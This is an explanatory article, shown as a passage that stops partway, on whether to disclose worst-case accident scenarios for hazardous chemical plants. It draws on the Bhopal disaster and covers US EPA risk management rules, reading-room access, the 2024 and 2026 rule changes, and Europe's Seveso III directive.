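# Worst-case scenario disclosure and precaution in deciding whether to adopt hazardous technologies

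## What question did the Bhopal disaster raise about dangerous technologies?

Worst-case scenario disclosure means telling the public how severe an accident with a dangerous technology could be. Precaution means guarding against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Both matter most for technologies with large benefits and a small or unknown chance of disaster, because people who learn how bad an accident could be may conclude that nobody should adopt the technology. Engineers, economists and lawyers developed their arguments about disclosure and precaution from industrial accidents, and some writers now apply those arguments to advanced AI.

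Much of the debate goes back to the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, when a storage tank at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, released a cloud of toxic gas over the city and killed thousands of people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, ranks it as the worst accident on record in the chemical industry. Jasanoff (1988), in *The Bhopal disaster and the right to know*, recounts that it led activists around the world to renew their demands for information about hazardous technologies, and that American disclosure laws soon followed.

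### The night of the release

Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American Union Carbide Corporation held 50.9 per cent, made the insecticide Sevin at the factory. The key ingredient was methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a vapour twice as heavy as air. MIC reacts with water and releases heat, which speeds up the reaction. Union Carbide knew about this danger. Its manuals from 1976 and 1978, which Eckerman and Børsen quote in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, warn that the reaction may start slowly and then turn violent.

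*Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) gives the fullest early account of the night. Robert Ayres was a professor of engineering and public policy, and Pradeep Rohatgi directed a government research laboratory in Bhopal at the time of the accident. They report that the company's operating manual required staff to keep the MIC near 0°C and leave spare space in the tanks. If gas still escaped, a scrubber (a tower of circulating caustic soda) was meant to neutralise it, a flare to burn it, and jets of water to knock down small amounts. A siren was meant to warn the staff and the neighbourhood.

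Most of this safety equipment was out of action by December. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, staff shut down the refrigeration plant and disconnected the temperature alarm in June. In October they stopped producing MIC and put the scrubber on standby. The flare was down for maintenance. Tank 610 still held 41 tonnes of MIC.

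On 2 December, between 450 and 900 kg of water got into that tank. Ayres and Rohatgi think it probably came from workers washing pipes without inserting the metal sheet that should have sealed off the rest of the system. Union Carbide's investigators accepted that this was possible, but also proposed that someone had added water through a nitrogen line, by mistake or on purpose. The company later blamed sabotage, which numerous independent sources have disputed, according to Broughton (2005) in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*.

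At 11 p.m. the operators saw that the pressure in the tank had risen and assumed the gauge was faulty. Half an hour later workers felt their eyes sting. The supervisor decided to look for the leak after the tea break. At about 12:45 a.m. the tank began to rumble, the safety valve gave way and gas poured from a vent 33 metres up. The operator sounded the siren at 12:50, but staff switched off the outside siren after five minutes, as company procedure required, and did not sound it again at full strength until 2:30.

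Union Carbide's investigators blamed the disaster on the gradual degradation of well-designed safeguards. Ayres and Rohatgi argue that the safeguards were inadequate even in working order, because the scrubber was far too small for a release of this size, the flare would have set off an explosion, and the water curtain reached only 12 to 15 metres. The release rate supports their view. Even on their most generous estimate, the scrubber could neutralise about eight tonnes an hour, while the tank lost tens of tonnes in roughly two hours. Working equipment would have reduced the harm, perhaps by a good deal, but nobody had designed it for the loss of a whole tank.

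Nobody knows how many people died, and estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. HSE gives about 2,000 deaths within a short time and Broughton at least 3,800 immediately, while Amnesty International's *30 years is too long… to get justice* (2014) gives up to 10,000 within three days. Broughton also cites reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the following two decades. Official totals have changed with the compensation claims. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) traces the rise from 2,660 deaths to the 3,000 or so that the court assumed when it approved a settlement in 1989, and then to 5,479 in October 2022. By then the government also counted 5,125 cases of permanent disability, 34,343 of temporary disability and 527,727 minor injuries, compared with the 50,000 minor injuries the court had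 allowed for in 1989.

Missing records account for much of the rest. Anil Agarwal, an environmental journalist who reached Bhopal just after the leak, quotes a hospital doctor's estimate that relatives carried away 500 to 1,000 bodies before anyone could register the deaths. Ayres and Rohatgi add that many people died after fleeing to the surrounding countryside, where nobody kept a systematic count. Others left the city for good, and later health studies lost track of them. The number of registered deaths is therefore best treated as a minimum.

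### Who knew what beforehand

Union Carbide sent three experts from the United States to inspect the plant in 1982. They listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, according to Eckerman and Børsen. Ayres and Rohatgi reproduce passages from the inspection that closely resemble what happened later: leaking valves were common, workers cleaned filters without sealing off the lines, and material from the scrubber could contaminate a tank. Yet the inspectors reported noticing "no situations involving imminent danger or requiring immediate correction." The works manager later told a newspaper that the plant had made all the improvements the inspectors asked for, which Ayres and Rohatgi consider much too optimistic.

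A second internal warning concerned the sister plant at Institute, West Virginia. *Rethinking Bhopal*, published by the survivors' charity Bhopal Medical Appeal, reports that a company safety survey of September 1984 described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in an MIC storage tank there. The survey is evidence of what the parent company knew, but it does not establish that anyone in Bhopal had read it.

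The best-known warnings from outside the company came from the journalist Rajkumar Keswani. Janata Weekly's *Rajkumar Keswani’s Warning About a Gas Tragedy in Bhopal* describes articles on the plant's safety that he published in the local weekly Rapat in 1982, one headlined with a plea to readers to save the city. He wrote again in the newspaper Jansatta in 1984, and Ayres and Rohatgi say he "virtually predicted the accident". The workers' union put out 6,000 posters about the dangers. In March 1983 a local lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, served a legal notice on the company, demanding that it stop producing toxic gases that endangered 50,000 people nearby. The news outlet Madhyamam reports that the works manager dismissed his charges as "baseless".

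State officials also had reason to worry. Ayres and Rohatgi count at least six serious accidents at the plant before December 1984, one of them fatal. The fatal accident led the state government to commission a report from a local chemistry professor, but the labour minister later denied having seen it. The state had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and only two worked from Bhopal. The inspectors regarded this plant as a model of safety compared with some others. Broughton is more critical, arguing that local government knew of the safety problems but held back because it feared losing a large employer.

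The neighbours had heard that the plant was dangerous, but they had learned to live with it. A driver named Ramnarayan Jadav told Agarwal that he smelled gas at 11:30 that night and stayed at home for another 45 minutes, because similar leaks came about every eight days and always passed. The siren was not a reliable warning either, since it went off about 20 times a week. Nobody had told the neighbours how far a large release would travel, how many people it would reach, or what to do if one happened. Even Khan's notice, the most specific public warning, underestimated the number of people in danger by a factor of ten, since the gas reached more than 500,000.

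### Why a worst case is not yet a risk

Tank 610 was a hazard, meaning something able to cause harm, from the day it held methyl isocyanate (MIC). A worst-case scenario for it would describe the most severe outcome under stated assumptions, such as the whole tank emptying at night while a light wind blows towards the most crowded streets. Risk is the harm that could occur taken together with its probability, so the scenario alone would not measure the risk because it leaves out probability.

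If that worst case were 4,000 deaths, an invented figure, a one-in-a-million chance of it per year would mean an expected loss of 0.004 deaths a year. A one-in-a-hundred chance would mean 40 deaths a year, ten thousand times as many, though the worst case is 4,000 deaths either way. At Bhopal during 1984, the risk similarly grew while the hazard stayed the same. A full Tank 610 could do as much damage in May as in December, but by December staff had switched off the refrigeration, the temperature alarm and the scrubber. Storing the MIC in small drums, which Ayres and Rohatgi think would have been much safer, would instead have reduced the worst case, whatever the chance of a leak.

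Bhopal came close to being a case of uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot responsibly estimate their chances. An engineer might have given the refrigeration, the scrubber, the flare and the spare tank a one in a hundred chance each of being unavailable, then multiplied the four to get a one in a hundred million chance of all being unavailable at once. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. But the factory was losing money and had stopped making MIC, and several safeguards lapsed in the same few months for related reasons. Ayres and Rohatgi remark that the combination would have looked almost impossibly unlikely until it occurred, although nearly every component failure had happened before.

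People who accept all these facts can still disagree about what to do. Cost-benefit analysis compares options by the sum of their gains and losses, weighted by probability and usually stated in money. For Bhopal, it would weigh the crops saved and wages paid against the running costs and expected deaths, which would require an estimate of how likely a leak was. A precautionary approach would call for smaller tanks, empty land around the plant or a different process even before anyone had shown that a large leak was likely.

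### What the neighbours could have done with the worst case

The Bhopal disaster raised three questions that are easy to confuse: whether people living near the plant should have known the worst case, whether they could have used that knowledge, and whether the plant should have been there at all.

The usual argument for silence is that disclosure causes needless fear. Ayres and Rohatgi suspect that staff turned off the siren for this reason, and they mention commercial secrecy as another possible motive. Fear can be harmful. When the government announced that it would restart the plant to use up the remaining MIC, over 100,000 people left the city within days, some from hospital beds. But they fled after a catastrophe, and after officials had contradicted one another about the danger, so their flight is weak evidence of how people would respond to calm information given years in advance.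 Ayres and Rohatgi judge that a public information programme would have been cheap and that its absence is hard to excuse.

Some knowledge of what to do would have helped residents that night. Many ran downwind. The head of the government's scientific team said they should have stayed indoors, closed their eyes and breathed through a wet cloth, and he believed this would have saved almost everyone who died. Nobody could test that opinion, and it may be too hopeful for the houses nearest the fence. Keswani's experience partly fits this view. He knew about the gas, and in Outlook India's *Every Breath A Stranglehold* he recalls telling his family to cover their noses with wet handkerchiefs and get away from the plant. They survived, though in the confusion he first rode his scooter towards the factory.

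People need to know what the gas is and what to do when the siren sounds, and none of this advice depends on a worst-case figure. The worst case matters for slower decisions, such as whether to live near the plant or to demand smaller tanks, but the neighbours had few options in these decisions. Ayres and Rohatgi say that the squatters beside the factory had come for the chance of work and for its water taps. Jasanoff concludes that knowledge means little without the power to act on it in time, and that people with a right to know should therefore take part in decisions about importing a technology while a choice is still open.

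Part of the question is whether the plant was in the right place. Eckerman and Børsen write that the state had set aside a zone for dangerous industries, chosen with the prevailing wind in mind, but allowed Union Carbide to build the MIC unit at its existing site near the railway station. Ayres and Rohatgi stress that most of the squatters arrived after the factory was built, and that the state government made them legal owners only months before the leak. A site that seemed tolerable when a plant opened could become deadly as people settled nearby, even if the plant itself did not change.

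The disaster also raised the question of how to make the insecticide. Union Carbide had made it without MIC from 1958 to 1973, then changed the process for economic reasons. But the older process would have required the plant to store phosgene, another lethal gas. India wanted pesticides to help feed a growing population under threat of famine.

### Can anyone design a totally safe chemical process?

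Ayres and Rohatgi asked whether anyone could, even in principle, know enough about a complex chemical process in advance to design a totally safe system, and they thought not. Part of their case was that before Bhopal nobody had recorded a runaway reaction of commercial-grade MIC with itself. Chemists believed that traces of phosgene kept it stable, but did not know how. After the disaster, it seemed conceivable that the phosgene had helped to start the reaction. Two more tanks of MIC remained on the site, and neither Union Carbide nor the German manufacturer Bayer could name an inhibitor that was sure to work.

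The other part is human error. Studies made for the nuclear industry suggested that a practised operator errs at least once in 10,000 opportunities, and more probably once in 1,000. In a life-threatening emergency, the rate rises to around one in four. Automation moves the errors into design, software and maintenance. Designers can reduce the chance of catastrophe below any level they choose by spending more on back-up systems, but they cannot reduce it to zero.

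This claim is persuasive in general, but as an account of Bhopal it is somewhat generous to the company, whose manuals described the reaction between MIC and water and whose inspectors had seen the leaking valves. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the main planning failure was not imagining a worst case and taking it seriously. Imagining a worst case takes far less knowledge than designing a perfect plant. Management could have asked what 41 tonnes of MIC would do to people in the nearest streets without foreseeing which valve would stick, but it seems never to have done so. In 1984 the company reportedly turned down an extra $100 million of liability cover that would have cost $36,000 a year, which Ayres and Rohatgi take as a sign of how large a loss it thought possible.

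They did not conclude that society should abandon such processes. They argued that if fear of liability made chemical firms innovate more slowly, farmers would lose crops to insects that had grown resistant to the old products, and that in the very long run this and other indirect losses could outweigh the Bhopal disaster. They gave no figures for the comparison, and most of the farmers who stood to gain from a new insecticide did not live near the tank.

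## What goes into a chemical plant's worst-case scenario, and who may see it?

Managers at Bhopal seem never to have asked how far the contents of one full tank could spread. In the United States, about 11,500 plants must now calculate this distance and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The rule covers any site that holds more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme lists water treatment works, farm suppliers, food manufacturers and warehouses, as well as refineries and chemical factories.

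Each plant files a risk management plan, which covers its hazards, accident record, safeguards and emergency procedures. The plan includes an offsite consequence analysis, an estimate of how far from the plant a release could harm people and how many people live within that distance. Congress has restricted access to the analysis since 1999, while the rules on the rest of the plan have changed with almost every administration since 2017.

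### How the calculation works

EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) gives plants a method that needs only simple equations and printed tables, though they may use a computer model instead. Plant staff must take the largest quantity of a listed chemical in any single vessel or pipe and assume that all of it escapes. They may take account of written limits on how full a tank can be, so a tank that can hold 100 tonnes counts as 80 if plant procedures set that as the maximum. They do not have to explain how the vessel would fail or estimate how likely that is.

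Staff must also assume that a toxic gas, including one stored as a liquid under pressure, escapes completely within 10 minutes, so the release rate per minute is the quantity divided by ten. This is a harsh assumption, since Tank 610 at Bhopal took roughly two hours to lose its tens of tonnes. For a toxic liquid, staff assume that the whole tank spills at once and forms a pool one centimetre deep, and they calculate how fast the pool evaporates.

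For a flammable chemical, plants assume that the whole quantity forms a cloud and explodes, and they estimate how far away the blast could still shatter windows and partly demolish houses. These distances are usually much shorter than those for toxic chemicals, which account for the very large worst-case circles. In EPA's example, the distance for 50,000 pounds of propane is 0.3 miles.

Plants may count only passive safeguards in the worst-case scenario, meaning those that work without power, moving parts or people. A wall around a tank qualifies, as does a building that would survive the force of the release. The refrigeration, scrubber, flare and water jets at Bhopal all needed power or staff, so none would have counted.

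A passive safeguard can greatly reduce the release rate in a worst-case scenario. In an EPA example, a refrigerated tank holds 50,000 pounds of liquid chlorine inside a walled area of 275 square feet. The wall keeps the spilled pool small, so the chlorine boils off at only 73 pounds a minute. If the plant kept the same amount under pressure, the rate under the 10-minute rule would be 5,000 pounds a minute. A railway tank car with 90 tons of chlorine under pressure would release 18,000 pounds a minute (180,000 pounds over 10 minutes). That is almost 250 times the rate of the refrigerated tank, although the car holds less than four times as much chlorine.

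EPA also requires the scenario to assume a wind of 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace, and air so stable that the cloud hardly mixes with it, as happens on calm, clear nights. A plant that uses its own model may assume stronger wind or less stable air only if local records for the previous three years show no conditions worse than those it assumes.

Staff then look up how far the cloud would travel before it thinned to the "toxic endpoint", a concentration that EPA sets for each chemical. Beyond that distance, a short exposure should not cause serious injury. Many people within that distance would survive.

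The distance depends heavily on the terrain, because buildings and trees stir the air and dilute the gas. In another of EPA's examples, a tank releases 2,500 pounds of diborane, a very toxic gas, at a site with many obstructions, and the distance is 8.1 miles. EPA's table for flat, open country gives 22 miles for the same release.

The last step is to draw a circle around the tank, with that distance as its radius, and estimate how many people live inside it. The result partly determines how strictly EPA regulates the plant. The requirements are minimal if the circle contains no homes, schools or other places where the public could be exposed, and the process has had no recent accident that affected people outside the plant.

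### A tank of ethylene oxide

EPA's guidance includes a full calculation for a tank in open country holding 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment. Releasing the gas over ten minutes gives a rate of 1,000 pounds a minute. The endpoint is 0.09 milligrams per litre of air, and the nearest column in EPA's distance table is 0.1. In that column, the row for 1,000 pounds a minute gives 3.6 miles.

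A circle with that radius covers about 41 square miles. At a hypothetical density of 1,000 people per square mile, the plant would report about 41,000 people at risk in its worst case. The table below applies the same density and EPA table to some other ways of storing the chemical.

| How the plant stores it | Release rate (pounds a minute) | Distance (miles) | People in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
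| One 10,000-pound tank outdoors | 1,000 | 3.6 | 41,000 |
| The same tank inside a building | 550 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| Five separate 2,000-pound tanks outdoors | 200 | 2.0 | 13,000 |
| One 100,000-pound tank outdoors | 10,000 | 9.3 | 270,000 |

The building lowers the figure because EPA lets plants assume that only 55 per cent of the gas escapes during the 10 minutes. Dividing the chemical among five tanks lowers it more, because the official scenario covers the failure of only one tank. Ayres and Rohatgi used the same reasoning when they recommended small drums for the MIC at Bhopal. But the plant still has 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide on site, and the smaller figure is reassuring only if nothing is likely to break all five tanks together.

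The choice of model affects the result almost as much as the choice of tank. EPA ran the original example through two computer models with the same assumptions. ALOHA gave a distance of 2.2 miles, and WHAZAN gave 2.7. At the same population density, ALOHA's distance would put 15,000 people in the circle instead of 41,000. A plant could therefore cut its reported population by almost two-thirds just by changing its software.

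### Is the official worst case too high or too low?

The circle is much larger than the area a single accident would affect, because the wind carries the gas in one direction, over a strip or a wedge. A 30-degree wedge would cover a twelfth of the circle, and about 3,400 of the 41,000 people near the ethylene oxide tank would be in its path. The circle is still useful because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow, and it shows everywhere the gas could reach. But people can easily mistake the population of the circle for the number of people one release would reach.

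The distance is probably too long as well. A cloud moving at 1.5 metres a second needs more than an hour to travel 3.6 miles and about seven and a half hours to travel 25 miles, the longest distance in EPA's tables. The wind would have to stay slow and steady throughout. EPA concedes that the combination of conditions it assumes is rare and unlikely to last long. It also warns that results beyond about 6 to 10 miles are very coarse, because experiments and accidents have provided almost no measurements at such distances to check them against.

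Yet a real accident could be worse than the official worst case. EPA says this could happen with very high temperatures or pressures inside the plant, or with unusual weather, such as a layer of warm air that traps the gas near the ground. The single-vessel rule leaves a larger gap, because a fire, a flood or an attacker could open several tanks at once, and the method leaves out this possibility even when tanks stand side by side. The method also allows for written procedures, but these work only if staff follow them, and the staff at Bhopal had stopped following the manual.

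EPA's method can also understate the danger from liquids. MIC is normally a liquid, so the method would treat a release from a tank like Bhopal's Tank 610 as a liquid spill, and a plant with a wall around the tank could report a small, slowly evaporating pool. At Bhopal, the MIC escaped as gas through a high vent, so a wall around the tank would not have contained it.

EPA chose fixed assumptions partly so that people could compare plants. A local official can reasonably conclude that a plant with a 10-mile circle deserves attention before one with a 1-mile circle. But neither distance is a forecast or an upper limit on how far an accident could reach.

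EPA strongly urges communities to base their planning on the alternative scenario rather than the worst case. The alternative scenario is a less severe accident that the plant considers more likely, such as a split hose. It must still be serious enough to reach the endpoint beyond the fence, unless no such accident is possible. Staff assume more typical weather, with wind twice as fast and less stable air, and may count active safeguards such as water sprays and automatic valves. They must report one alternative scenario for each toxic chemical, whereas a single worst case can usually represent all the toxic chemicals on the site.

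The alternative scenario gives fire crews a more realistic accident to prepare for, but EPA leaves most of the assumptions to the plant. A cautious manager and an optimistic one could describe quite different accidents at identical plants and both comply with the rule. The worst-case scenario gives managers less room to make their plant look safe.

### From public plans to reading rooms

Congress first gave Americans a general right to information about local chemicals in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, less than two years after Bhopal. The act set up local emergency planning committees, which must write a response plan for their area, review it every year and tell residents about chemicals nearby. Residents can ask a committee for a plant's inventory or for the safety data sheets that describe each chemical. The system depends on active committees, but EPA's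 *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, almost a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status.

Residents can learn from an inventory that a plant holds chlorine, but not how far the chlorine could spread. Congress addressed this gap in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act to require plants to analyse hypothetical accidents, send the results to federal, state and local government, and make them available to the public. EPA then issued detailed rules, listing the chemicals in 1994 and setting out the plants' duties in 1996.

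At first EPA wanted everyone to see the results. The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explains EPA's reasoning that regulation alone could not guarantee safety, but residents and officials who knew about local hazards could press companies to reduce them. EPA therefore designed an electronic form for the plans so it could post them all online.

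The Federal Bureau of Investigation and other security agencies objected because they feared that anyone in the world could anonymously use the plans to find the plants where an attack would do the most harm. In response, EPA posted the plans without the sections that contained the offsite consequence analysis. But the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, still entitled them to the missing sections in electronic form, and anyone who obtained the whole set could have posted it online.

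Congress closed the loophole on 5 August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The Act exempted the analyses from freedom of information requests for at least a year and required the government to set permanent rules within that time, after studying the security risk and safety benefit of disclosure. The Department of Justice and EPA issued the rules on 4 August 2000.

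Under these rules, which still apply, a member of the public can read the analyses on paper in a federal reading room. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors must show official photo identification and sign a form. They may take notes but may not copy or remove anything. They can see the analyses for up to ten plants a month, and the plants can be anywhere in the country. EPA's 2026 proposal gives the limit as ten a year, but this appears to be a mistake, since the 2000 rule and EPA's instructions to visitors both set it at ten a month.

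Visitors who prove where they live or work can also see the analyses of all the plants that could affect their local committee's area. The monthly limit therefore hardly affects neighbours, and mainly obstructs people who want to study plants across the country, such as journalists, campaigners and anyone choosing a plant to attack.

Distance is a greater obstacle for neighbours. EPA's list shows no reading room in 13 states, including Virginia, Oregon and Minnesota, and Indiana's only one is in South Bend, in the far north of the state. Most rooms require an appointment, often several days ahead, so that staff can have the papers printed and delivered. EPA admits that even large states have few rooms and that these are generally not close to the communities an accident could affect.

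People can get some information without visiting a reading room. EPA and the Department of Justice's public summary, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), describes an online service that lets people enter an address and learn whether it might lie inside any plant's circle. The service does not name the plant, but it refers people to agencies that can. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* shows that the service is still running.

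Local committees and fire departments may also let residents read the analyses for nearby plants. They may pass on the distances and population figures, but not in the format of the plan or of EPA's database. Plants may publish their own analyses, and some had done so by 2000.

The 1999 law and the 2000 rules mainly restrict the complete, searchable collection of worst-case scenarios, the form most useful to someone comparing targets. A determined neighbour can still find out the worst case for a particular plant. But neighbours must first suspect that there is something to find out, and at Bhopal most people had grown used to the leaks.

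### A right to ask that no plant has had to honour

The 1999 law covers only the offsite consequence analysis. EPA can decide how to share the rest of a plan, which includes the names of the chemicals, the accident history and the emergency arrangements. It has changed its approach repeatedly.

In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, EPA gave any member of the public the right to request this information directly from a plant, which would have 45 days to reply. Plants would also have to advertise that the information was available and hold a public meeting within 90 days of a serious accident. In December 2019, under the first Trump administration, EPA withdrew the right to request information and kept only the meetings. It argued that the earlier rule had given too little weight to security, because pieces of information that were harmless separately could reveal a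 plant's weaknesses when combined.

EPA restored the right in March 2024, under the Biden administration, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the plant. It chose six miles because 90 per cent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within that range. The other 10 per cent are longer, so the limit excludes some people who could be harmed. Someone living seven miles from the diborane tank in EPA's example would be inside its 8.1-mile worst-case circle but would have no right to ask the plant about it.

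The 2024 rule also required plants to provide the information in other languages and to keep a record of requests for five years. Plants would have to disclose, with their reasons, some of the recommendations they had rejected for closing safety gaps between current standards and those in force when the plant was built. This disclosure might have been the most revealing one for a neighbour, since it would have shown which known improvements the company had decided not to make.

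Neither version of the right has yet helped a plant's neighbours. Most of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*. The 2024 rule gave plants three years to prepare, and several of the rule's duties are due to begin in May 2027, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In January 2025, EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* still said that people could contact a plant but its owners did not have to give them the plan.

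On 1 March 2024, EPA launched an online tool that let people search for plants on a map and see most of the information in their plans other than the offsite consequence analysis. EPA had taken it down by spring 2025, when the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters asked for its return in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The coalition then made its own map, which also shows how close the plants are to schools and hospitals and which it updates about once a week, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. Removing the official map has therefore done little to hide where the plants are, but it has made the information harder to find for residents who have never heard of the coalition.

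### The 2026 proposal

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to abolish the right to request information from plants before it takes effect. EPA would publish the information itself through a reduced version of the online tool. For each plant, users would see:

- the names of the regulated chemicals and their safety data sheets
- the accident history
- whether the plant's own staff would respond to a release, how it would notify people, and how to reach the local emergency planning committee
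- the dates of planned emergency exercises

The tool would have no map, and users could search only by county or plant name. EPA argues that a county search would still let residents discover plants they had not heard of, while making the data less useful to criminals. Plants would no longer have to advertise that information was available, translate it or disclose the recommendations they had rejected.

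For most residents, a working website would be more useful than a right to ask a company for information and wait 45 days. It would cover every regulated plant, and users would not have to live within six miles or identify themselves to the company. But losing the map is a drawback, because a list of names does not show which plants are close to home, and a resident near a county boundary would have to know to search the next county too. EPA suggests asking the local committee for anything the website leaves out, but by its own count many committees may not be active.

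Nothing would substitute for the rejected recommendations, which would have described the particular plant. A safety data sheet describes a chemical in general terms and is much the same at every plant that uses the chemical.

EPA also asked for comments on two weaker options. It could run the tool without writing it into the regulations, which would let a later administration remove it easily. Or it could take the tool down permanently and leave people to rely on reading rooms, local officials and freedom of information requests. EPA acknowledges that the second option might break the law, because federal agencies must publish records electronically once people have requested them three or more times and are likely to do so again.

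None of these options would put worst-case distances online. The 1999 law and the rules that the Department of Justice and EPA made under it in 2000 limit access to those distances, and the proposal would change neither.

The proposal was not yet final in August 2026. EPA accepted comments until 11 May, and the tool remains offline. In its briefing *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year. Until EPA issues one, the 2024 rule remains in force, and plants must prepare to answer requests starting in May 2027.

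### What European neighbours learn without asking

The European Union takes the opposite approach to disclosure. Its Seveso III Directive of 2012 is named after the Italian town where a factory accident in 1976 released dioxin over the surrounding homes. The directive divides sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold.

Every site in either tier must have basic information permanently available to the public, including online. This covers, in simple terms, what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds and what harm they can cause. It also covers how people will be warned, what they should do, and when the site was last officially inspected. Upper-tier sites must add a summary of the main types of major accident that could happen, their possible effects on health and the environment, and the measures to control them.

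In Europe, people who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must also receive clear safety instructions without having to ask for them. Authorities must ensure that this happens at least every five years and that schools and hospitals in the area receive the instructions too. Americans who live near a plant, by contrast, have to seek out information through a reading room, a website or a committee.

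The directive also lets people see an upper-tier site's safety report on request. In this long technical document, the operator describes possible major accidents, how likely they are or what could cause them, and which areas they could affect, often with maps. Neighbours can therefore learn more from it than from the American worst case, which leaves out probability. But the directive has no single formula like EPA's, and national authorities assess accidents differently, so the results are harder to compare between countries.

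European operators may ask the authorities to withhold parts of the safety report or the inventory for reasons such as public security or commercial confidentiality. If the authorities agree, the operator must still publish an edited version, such as a non-technical summary, with at least general information about the hazards and their possible effects on people and the environment. A resident may therefore know that a chlorine cloud could reach the town and what to do if it does, but never see the map showing how far it could spread.

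The American rules put more weight on that distance, which matters most when officials decide where to allow plants and homes. Residents on the night of the Bhopal disaster would have found instructions more useful, and the European rules put more weight on those.

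## Does publishing worst-case scenarios make plants safer, or help attackers?

Before setting permanent rules on access to worst-case scenarios, the government carried out two studies that Congress had ordered. EPA studied whether publishing the scenarios would lead plants to prevent accidents, and the Department of Justice studied whether posting them online would help terrorists and other criminals. Both agencies reported on 18 April 2000. Later research has added little. Disclosure has probably led some plants to store less of a dangerous chemical or stop using it, but there is no good evidence that it reduces accidents, and none that it has caused attacks.

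### The two assessments of April 2000

EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) predicts that accidents would become significantly fewer and less severe if the public could easily see the scenarios. EPA could not say how large the reduction would be.

EPA had no direct evidence that publishing worst-case scenarios made plants safer. Plants had filed their first plans only in June 1999, and Congress closed off public access to the worst-case sections within weeks, so EPA reasoned from other programmes that publish information about dangers. It expected residents and reporters to compare plants' worst-case distances and press for changes. This pressure mattered a good deal because, for many plants that already followed other safety rules, working out the scenarios and filing a public plan might be the only significant new duty.

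The plans showed that accidents were common. In the five years to mid-1999, 1,086 plants reported 1,913 accidents, which killed 33 people, injured about 8,300 and forced 221,000 to leave or stay indoors. But all 33 deaths happened on plant grounds. EPA knew of only one toxic release in the United States in which exposure to the chemical had contributed to a neighbour's death: an ammonia leak at a Florida ice plant in January 2000. Ordinary accidents therefore provide little evidence about the disaster that a worst-case scenario describes.

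The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) calls the danger of an attempt to cause a chemical release "both real and credible". In their joint summary of the two studies, the department and EPA add that police had stopped domestic groups from carrying out such a plan twice in the previous two years. Nobody had succeeded in the United States, though armies and armed groups had done so abroad. The department thought that a searchable collection of the scenarios would offer "one-stop shopping" to anyone choosing among 15,000 plants. It considered the distances and population figures the most sensitive part, because they would let someone rank plants by the damage a release could do.

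EPA and the Department of Justice both believed that people use information far more when it is easy to find and already interpreted, though EPA was thinking of neighbours and the Department of Justice of attackers. EPA also pointed out that skilled and motivated people could estimate the scenarios from public data with relative ease, while most residents never would. If so, restricting access hinders residents more than it hinders a determined attacker. The Department of Justice replied that such estimates take some technical skill, and that no other source was as convenient for comparing plants. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the national collection offline, but a weak one for keeping residents from seeing the figure for a plant in their own town.

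Neither agency weighed the two dangers against each other. EPA put the cost of the reported accidents at about $650 million a year, nearly all of it property damage and lost production. Suppose disclosure cut this by a tenth, or $65 million a year. An attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $5.4 billion at the $5.4 million per death that EPA used. On these invented assumptions, disclosure would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Nobody has measured either the reduction in accident costs or the added chance of an attack, and the calculation leaves out any accident on the scale of Bhopal that disclosure might prevent.

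Both sides complained about the compromise, which let people read the analyses on paper in federal reading rooms. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) that activists would put the information online themselves. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that activists accused the government of using national security as an excuse for secrecy.

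### What the fall in toxic emissions can show

EPA's main evidence came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which factories report each year how much of some 650 toxic chemicals they release or send elsewhere. Congress created it in the 1986 right-to-know act, and EPA first published the figures in 1989. Between 1988 and 1997, reported emissions of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell 43 per cent, while industrial production grew. EPA described a broad consensus that publication, followed by analysis from campaigners and journalists, had led companies to act.

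Other things besides publication could have caused the drop in reported emissions. EPA acknowledged that some factories had changed how they estimated their emissions, which lowers the figures without reducing pollution. Companies said they had realised they were letting valuable materials escape. If they noticed this because they had to measure their emissions, a confidential report to the government might have worked as well. Some states also passed stricter pollution laws, which EPA credits partly to the inventory. The inventory covered the whole country from the start, so there is no group of similar factories that measured their emissions but kept the results private.

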